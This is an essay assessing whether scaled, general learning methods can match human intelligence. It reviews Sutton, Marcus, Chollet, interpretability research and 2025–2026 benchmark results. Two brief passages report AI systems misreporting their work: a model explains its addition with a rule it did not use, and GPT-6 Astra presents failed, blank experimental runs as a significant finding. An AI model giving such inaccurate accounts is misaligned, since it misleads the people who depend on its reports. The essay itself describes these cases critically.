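Zador argues that human intelligence is a specialized set of abilities, not a general one, so only a machine built much like a brain could match it. In 2019 he said that artificial networks were nowhere near the language ability of a four-year-old. Language models have since passed most adults on many language tasks, although their architecture only loosely resembles the brain, so his prediction has failed for language. His physical examples, such as loading a dishwasher, are harder to dismiss.

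### The bitter lesson

The best-known reply to people who want to build more knowledge into AI is Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that use more computation win in the end, "and by a large margin". He argues that building in human knowledge helps in the short term, but the improvement levels off, while general methods keep improving as computing power gets cheaper.

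His examples include chess, where programs that searched huge numbers of moves beat those based on human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed systems that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. He recommends two general methods, search and learning.

In a passage quoted in *The bitter lesson of AI research*, Sutton also says designers should leave out space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries, all of which he considers part of an endlessly complex outside world. He thinks they should build in only the methods that can discover such things. Several of the things he would leave out are on Marcus's list.

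Sutton agrees with Minsky that a mind contains a great variety of things. In the same passage, he calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He rejects only the idea that researchers should put them there by hand.

Marcus had already given a counterexample in AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. He pointed out that its programmers had supplied the rules, the layout of the board and Monte Carlo tree search, a method for exploring possible moves. DeepMind had nevertheless presented the program as learning from a blank slate. The programmers had also built in the fact that rotating a Go board changes nothing important. They left this out of the chess version, because rotating a chessboard does matter.

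He also credited much of deep learning's success to convolution, a design that applies the same weights at every position in an image. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a similar objection to Sutton's essay within days of its publication. Brooks thought AI still relied on human ingenuity, which had moved into designing networks and preparing data.

Later experiments tested whether these built-in parts were necessary. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google cut images into patches and fed them to a transformer with very little built-in knowledge of how images work. It did worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on 1.3 million images but better when trained on about 300 million, because the extra data made up for the missing structure.

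In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to judge chess moves without searching ahead. It reached grandmaster strength in fast online games against people. But its training data came from Stockfish, a chess program that searches extensively. The experiment shows that a network can learn from the results of a search, but not that it could have learned to play so well without a search program to produce its training data.

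### Scale and reward

Sutton's essay is about the history of methods. Gwern Branwen's 2020 essay on the scaling hypothesis explains why one simple method might produce many abilities. A network trained to predict the next word in all kinds of text can reduce its errors at first by learning which words are common, and then by learning grammar. The remaining errors are in places where the right word depends on facts or reasoning. For example, working out who committed the murder helps the network predict the word after "The murderer was" in a detective story.

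On this view, a large enough network trained on varied enough data develops abilities because they are the easiest remaining way to reduce its errors. Branwen also argued that the human brain is essentially a scaled-up primate brain. Zador, who takes the opposing side on innateness, also sees no evidence that human brains use any basic principle that a mouse's brain lacks.

The weak point of learning by prediction is how much data it needs. By common estimates, a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, while the 8-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier trained on 15 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as much. An ability can improve prediction and still take a lot of data to learn. If evolution gave children a small set of starting assumptions, finding those assumptions could greatly reduce the data that models need, as Marcus hopes.

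David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton made a still broader claim in *Reward is enough* (2021). They proposed that pursuing reward in a rich environment is enough to produce perception, memory, language, social intelligence and the other abilities people associate with intelligence. Their example is a squirrel whose only goal is to avoid hunger. To achieve that one goal, it has to recognize nuts, remember where it buried them, plan for winter and deal with other squirrels that might steal them.

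Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022). They dispute that a single number can represent everything an agent should care about. They note that animals have several drives that can conflict, and argue that an agent with a separate measure for each goal can adapt better when priorities change. They also think that training a powerful system to maximize one number is dangerous.

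A more technical objection comes from David Abel and colleagues (2021), who proved that no reward of a common simple type can express certain tasks. Suppose a robot must circle two rooms in the same direction, clockwise or counterclockwise, and its reward in each room depends only on its direction there. For both acceptable plans to earn the maximum, the two directions must earn the same amount in each room. But then circling one room clockwise and the other counterclockwise earns just as much. A reward that also depends on the direction taken in the previous room would fix this, so the result applies only to the simple type.

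The most important objection here is that *Reward is enough* describes a goal but not how an agent reaches it. Silver and colleagues say they offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. Evolution could itself count as a process with one goal, reproduction, and it produced the varied brains that Marcus cites. So a single reward is compatible with any number of mechanisms, including built-in ones.

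### Mechanisms that form during training

The strongest reply to the critics is that intelligence does need many mechanisms, but training creates them. A transformer's layers have much the same design, but their weights differ, so they can carry out different procedures.

Researchers can now observe some of these procedures. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced parts of the model with a substitute built from millions of "features" that each tend to respond to one recognizable thing. They then traced which features influenced which others as the model produced an answer.

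One of the traces shows how the model adds 36 and 59:

1. Some features respond to the approximate size of each number, and others respond to its last digit.
2. On one path, features for "about 36" and "about 60" activate a feature for a sum of about 92.
3. On another path, a feature that responds to a 6 plus a 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5.
4. The two paths meet. The number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and the model gives that answer.

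One path makes a rough estimate, and the other looks up an exact fact from a small memorized table. Training alone produced these two mechanisms for one task, much like the two that Marcus and Pinker proposed for verbs. The feature for 6 plus 9 also contributed to quite different tasks, such as working out the year of a journal article from its volume number.

Other traces revealed different procedures. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active first and then led to Austin. The researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, and the model answered Sacramento, which is good evidence that the intermediate step affected the answer. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhyming words became active before it started the second line.

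Training can also produce some of what Marcus thought designers might have to supply. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, whose programmers built in its board, this network was never given one, yet the researchers could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they altered this learned representation of the board, the network's predicted moves changed to match.

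Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and it describes the substitute more directly than the original model. The addition circuit also supports part of Chollet's complaint, because it doesn't use the column-by-column rule that works for numbers of any length. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, its reply described that rule, including carrying the 1, instead of the procedure they had observed.

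A mechanism formed by training can therefore be narrower than one a programmer would write. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni's networks, which failed to carry out "jump twice", are a more severe example. These failures reflect limits in the mechanisms that training finds, but a uniform architecture can still contain more than one mechanism.

### How specialized single neurons are

Lindsey and colleagues used features because most researchers thought individual units, or neurons, were too hard to interpret. On the standard view, a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent several unrelated concepts.

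Some neurons do have one main function, though. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in millions of Amazon reviews. They found one neuron whose activity showed whether a review was positive or negative, although they hadn't trained the network to track this.

Specialized neurons like this one are not comparable to the thousands of cell types in a brain, because a neuron that responds to commas and one that responds to French cities perform the same calculation on different inputs. Their specialization shows that a network's contents are varied, but evidence of varied mechanisms has to come from tracing how neurons work together.

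### What current systems are made of

Today's systems are also more varied than the networks Marcus criticized in 2018. Developers first train a transformer to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to improve its answers and its ability to solve problems step by step. When it runs, the system may try several solutions and choose between them, search the web, or write a program and run it.

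The networks have also become less uniform. Many large models use a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains multiple small networks and a learned "router" selects a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 256 of these experts in most layers and uses eight at a time, plus one that is always active. It uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters to process each token.

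The experts in a layer of a mixture-of-experts model all start with the same design, unlike the agents in Minsky's society of mind. Their differences come from training and don't necessarily match the divisions a person would choose. Mixtral's developers, for example, found no obvious experts for subjects such as biology or philosophy. A mixture of experts mainly lets developers add capacity without a matching increase in computation.

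Chollet reports that language models grew about 50,000 times in scale between 2019 and 2025, but without extra reasoning, their scores on the first version of ARC, his set of visual puzzles, rose only from 0% to about 10%. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76% at about $200 per puzzle, and 88% with far more computation. Chollet concludes that scale was not enough and that systems needed a way to recombine what they knew while working on a problem.

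He is right that making the old models bigger didn't solve his puzzles. But o3 was still a language model, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. This approach combines learning with more computation when the model is used, which is close to what Sutton recommended, and o3 had no built-in module for objects or space. The result counts against the simplest version of the scaling hypothesis but gives little support to Marcus's list.

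The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, provides a similar test. In 2024, Google DeepMind solved four of the six problems with two systems that combined neural networks with software for formal logic and geometry, the kind of hybrid that Marcus and Chollet favor. A year later, a version of the company's Gemini language model, a more general system, solved five of six without that software, working entirely in ordinary language.

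The critics' best evidence is the use of tools. When a language model writes a short program to sort a list and then runs it, it combines the network's intuition with exact rules executed by the computer. Marcus argued in July 2025 that the success of models with such tools had vindicated his call for hybrid systems. Chollet's proposal to use networks to guide a search for programs also looks much like what coding agents do when they write code, test it and try again.

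A defender of deep learning could answer that the tool is a general-purpose computer, which people use too, and that the model learned when and how to use it. Whether this counts as deep learning depends on whether the tool is considered part of the system. The critics are right that some exact work is better done outside the network, but the designers only had to add a way to run programs, not a separate mechanism for each subject.

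Designers still build in knowledge of particular subjects where mistakes are dangerous. According to Chollet, Waymo's self-driving cars keep a three-dimensional model of their surroundings that is full of assumptions supplied by engineers, and neural networks update it from the sensors. Engineers' existing knowledge is far more useful for driving than for Go, because a car can't learn about traffic by crashing millions of times, while a Go program can lose any number of games without harm.

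## What AI systems can and cannot do in late 2026

The calculation in the 2015 preprint implies that a two-level system of practical size would confuse most five-word sentences and do badly whenever it has to combine what it senses with what it knows. Nikolić thought human superiority was most obvious in understanding visual scenes, understanding natural speech and playing Go.

### Go, scenes, speech and sentences

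In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. AlphaGo searched through many possible continuations before each move, so a defender of Nikolić could give the search most of the credit. But DeepMind also tested the network from a later version, AlphaGo Zero, without search. It chose each move after a single pass over the board and earned a rating of 3,055. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, using search, was rated 3,144. At that gap, the network alone would win about 37% of games between them.

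Go has about 2 × 10<sup>170</sup> legal positions, so the network could have stored templates for only a tiny fraction of them. Its connections also stayed fixed during play, and it had no attention layers that might count as a third level of adaptation.

A benchmark called CLEVR comes close to testing Nikolić's argument about scenes. Each picture contains three to ten objects that vary in shape, size, color and material. The questions are about how the objects relate, such as whether the cube left of the red ball is metal. Each object can look 96 different ways, so by Nikolić's way of counting, ten objects have about 6.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> combinations, more than 25,000 times the number of responses he attributes to the brain. In 2017 Adam Santoro and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network on 70,000 of these pictures, and it answered 95.5% of questions about new ones correctly, compared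 with 92.6% for people.

The result refutes the counting argument, but it doesn't show that networks see as well as people, because CLEVR's pictures are computer-generated and much simpler than a real street or kitchen.

In October 2016, Microsoft reported that its speech recognizer got 5.9% of words wrong on recorded telephone conversations, the same error rate as professional transcribers. IBM then found that more careful transcribers got only 5.1% wrong. Microsoft's recognizer was therefore close to human accuracy within two years of the preprint.

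The WinoGrande test uses pairs of sentences in which a small change reverses the meaning. In an older example of this type, the reader has to say what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." The answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase if "big" is replaced with "small". GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, got 87.5% right, compared with 94% for people. A system that could not tell most five-word sentences apart would have scored about 50%.

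Driving, another of Nikolić's examples, is less clear-cut. Waymo has carried paying passengers without a driver since 2020, but its cars depend partly on knowledge that engineers built in.

### Practical size

Nikolić's claim applies only to systems of reasonable size, and the companies behind the strongest models don't publish the models' sizes. The size of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, is public. Its 671 billion parameters take up about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each, which fits on one server and is a little over 1% of the 58 terabytes that Nikolić's figures imply for the brain.

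The leading models also appear to take modest resources to run, judging by their prices. Anthropic charges $40 for every million tokens (roughly 750,000 words) that Claude Fable 5.2 writes, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Some of the most striking results took far more resources. Fable 5.2 coordinated over 1,000 copies working around the clock for eight days to design a prototype operating system, but even that required far less than a computer the size of Manhattan.

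### Problems with no stored answer

In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The first computer-checked version was 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which software can check every step of a proof. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines.

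Nobody had proved the hypothesis before, so this proof could have had no template. The achievement was joint and drew on more than a century of human mathematics, but the same would be true of a human proof. AI has had other successes in mathematics too. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest version of FrontierMath, a set of unpublished research-level problems, according to the newsletter Latent Space.

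Mathematics is a deep but narrow field, and Nikolić was worried about the range of situations that people meet. ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of François Chollet's puzzle test, is more relevant to that worry. It consists of small video games with no instructions, so a player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

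GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on a benchmark run by the ARC Prize Foundation. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the foundation's Greg Kamradt says the model used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. He considers this effectively equal to human performance on the benchmark, and says the model learned unfamiliar environments more efficiently than earlier models did.

OpenAI ran the test with an adapter that let the model keep its reasoning from one step to the next. MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI agents, considers this fair for a product that normally works that way, but objects that OpenAI's chart compared the score with those of older models tested under worse conditions. It adds that the ARC Prize team doesn't regard a perfect score as proof of general intelligence. The result is still hard to explain if the model can only match its input against stored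 patterns.

AI systems are further behind at controlling robots. On RoboDojo, a test in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, more than twice the scores of GPT-6 Astra (29.8%) and its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (27.6%). Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic as saying that the model, working from camera images, beat most systems built specifically to control robots. Anthropic also showed it using real robots to solve a puzzle cube and unscrew a bottle cap, and said it could do some tasks it had never explicitly trained on.

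This is fast progress in the area where Nikolić's case is strongest, since he expected decisions about walking and moving to require a third level. But a score of 65% in simulation is well short of what an adult can do in an unfamiliar kitchen, and no existing system can do the full range of tasks an adult does in a day.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon. METR times skilled people on a large set of mostly software tasks, then has a model attempt the same tasks. The model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to it to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that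 take people two hours, though it may take much less time to do them.

The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

The exact numbers are uncertain. In an earlier update, METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a plausible range of 170 to 729 minutes. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated how long the others would take. Revising the tasks and the testing software raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55%. These errors matter for forecasting, but they are small compared with an increase from one hour to more than twenty.

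A more serious problem is that the tasks are tidier than real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences: a computer can score every task, none involves other agents, and few penalize mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers.

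OpenAI's internal data support part of this criticism. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. By this measure, the 50% horizon for real work at OpenAI is a few hours, roughly a tenth of METR's highest figure.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam estimates that the length of task agents complete 80% of the time is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He calculates that estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times too high, respectively. Part of the difference arises because METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and Naam mentions an estimate that a specialist in the relevant area could be up to ten times as fast. That could account for most of the gap at 50% success, but not for the gap at 80%.

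Naam shows that AI systems are much less reliable at real work than benchmarks suggest. But OpenAI's own figures doubled in seven months, so the systems are improving quickly at real work too.

### Paid projects and office work

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, such as architecture, animation and data analysis. People judge whether a client would find the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. When Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In 45.6% of failures the work was below professional quality, and in 35.7% it was incomplete or badly put together. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, about twice as high as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

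The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded six models by the standard they would apply to an employee. The two best, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. On every task, the output would have needed revision or been unacceptable.

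GPT-6 Astra is a capable system, but it failed when it attempted a pilot experiment. It gave the models it was studying so few tokens that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented those blank results as an important finding about the models' abilities. Hong and colleagues had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try.

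*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but again no model met the standard for an employee on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

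According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, though the best ones improved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

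The models that reused old ideas can produce a second or a tenth idea when someone asks for one, so the reuse doesn't seem to come from the shortage of responses that Nikolić predicted. They did badly at judging which idea was good and at noticing when an attempt had gone wrong. This fits Ashby's speculation about intelligence as appropriate selection better than Nikolić's calculation, in which the agent runs out of responses to select from.

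Most adults could not complete an architect's project or design a useful AI evaluation either, so these failures are weak evidence about the everyday competence Nikolić has in mind. They matter much more for the stricter AI Impacts definition.

### Ten abilities and their average

In *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the range and skill of a well-educated adult's thinking. They took ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence tests and made each worth up to 10 points, so a total of 100 means AGI.

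| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's total of 57 includes a zero on one of the ten abilities. Fares Fourati proposed combining the ten scores in a way that penalizes unevenness, which lowers GPT-5's total to about 24. Given the ARC-AGI-3 result, later models would presumably do better at several abilities, especially on-the-spot reasoning.

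Ashby's law gives a reason to look at the separate scores, because a high average can hide a missing ability. In the table game, extra responses for one row don't help with another. Similarly, a model's superhuman mathematics doesn't make up for its inability to remember last week's meeting.

The profile also fits poorly with Nikolić's argument. If the main obstacle were the number of situations to tell apart, models should do worst where combinations multiply fastest. Yet GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing, the source of his 1.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> sentences, and zero for storing new memories, which is a missing function rather than a problem of too many combinations. Its 4 out of 10 for vision fits better, since he expected in his preprint that sensory detail would be harder than meaning.

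AI systems' abilities remained uneven in 2026. At OpenAI, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that required writing code for running and serving models. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI if the term means matching most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. From one prompt, the model worked out how to control an undocumented USB keyboard and wrote six games for it. Mollick's definition excludes the physical world, dealing with people and most actual jobs, but he still finds areas where the model falls well behind.

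### Sameness of answers

Language models also tend to give similar answers to open-ended questions. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all the answers compared time to a river or a weaver. The researchers repeated this with other open-ended requests and measured how close in meaning the answers were. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Models from different companies often produced similar ideas and sometimes the same phrases.

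This lack of variety is real, but it differs from the kind in Ashby's law, where random variation doesn't count. Suppose a model correctly answers four equally common questions, each of which has a different answer that the model always words the same way. If it instead chose at random between two wordings of each answer, the variety of its responses would rise from 2 bits to 3, but only 2 of those bits would depend on the question. A model would fall short by Ashby's standard only if it gave the same answer to questions that needed different ones.

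There is also evidence that models can produce more varied answers than they usually do. In 2025, Jiayi Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers at once, with a probability for each, instead of a single answer. In creative writing, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. Rewording the request would not have helped if the models were unable to give varied answers. The researchers attribute much of the sameness to training on human ratings, because raters tend to prefer familiar text.

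Sameness matters more when many copies of a model work together. If a thousand agents all start a research problem with the same idea, they may explore little more than one agent would, even though each can respond to a huge range of inputs.

### Which part did the work?

An AI system's success at a task can disprove the claim that the task is impossible for AI without showing which part of the system was responsible. A coding agent that fixes a program might succeed because of its trained weights, the text in its context, a search through several attempts, or a tool that someone else wrote. To find out, researchers have to remove one part and test the system again, as DeepMind did when it tested AlphaGo Zero's network without search.

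Outsiders can rarely do this with the leading models, whose designs are only partly public. Latent Space describes GPT-6 Astra as "lightly looped", which presumably means that it passes its activity through some layers more than once. Looping would not add a traverse in Nikolić's scheme, just as extra layers don't, but other features of a design could.

Even evaluators with special access can publish only some of what they see. Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up its research for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. So the performance of these systems is good evidence about what deep learning can achieve with tools and search added, but weaker evidence about what a plain two-level network can achieve. Older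 and simpler systems, such as the Go network, are more useful for judging that.

### What researchers expect

In a survey of 475 people for a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), published in March 2025, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about scaling, although the result is often taken as a verdict against deep learning. Much of the progress since then has come from reinforcement learning and from giving models more time to reason, so the majority could be right about scale and still have underestimated neural networks. The survey also doesn't show that anyone in that majority shared Nikolić's reasons.

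Forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too cautious. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organization 80,000 Hours, scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had forecast that models would score 32% on the math benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

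A computer can check answers to FrontierMath problems, and reinforcement learning improves AI systems fastest on tasks of that kind. Forecasters who were too cautious about FrontierMath might not be too cautious about research judgment or housework. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on tasks that are hard to check to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America.
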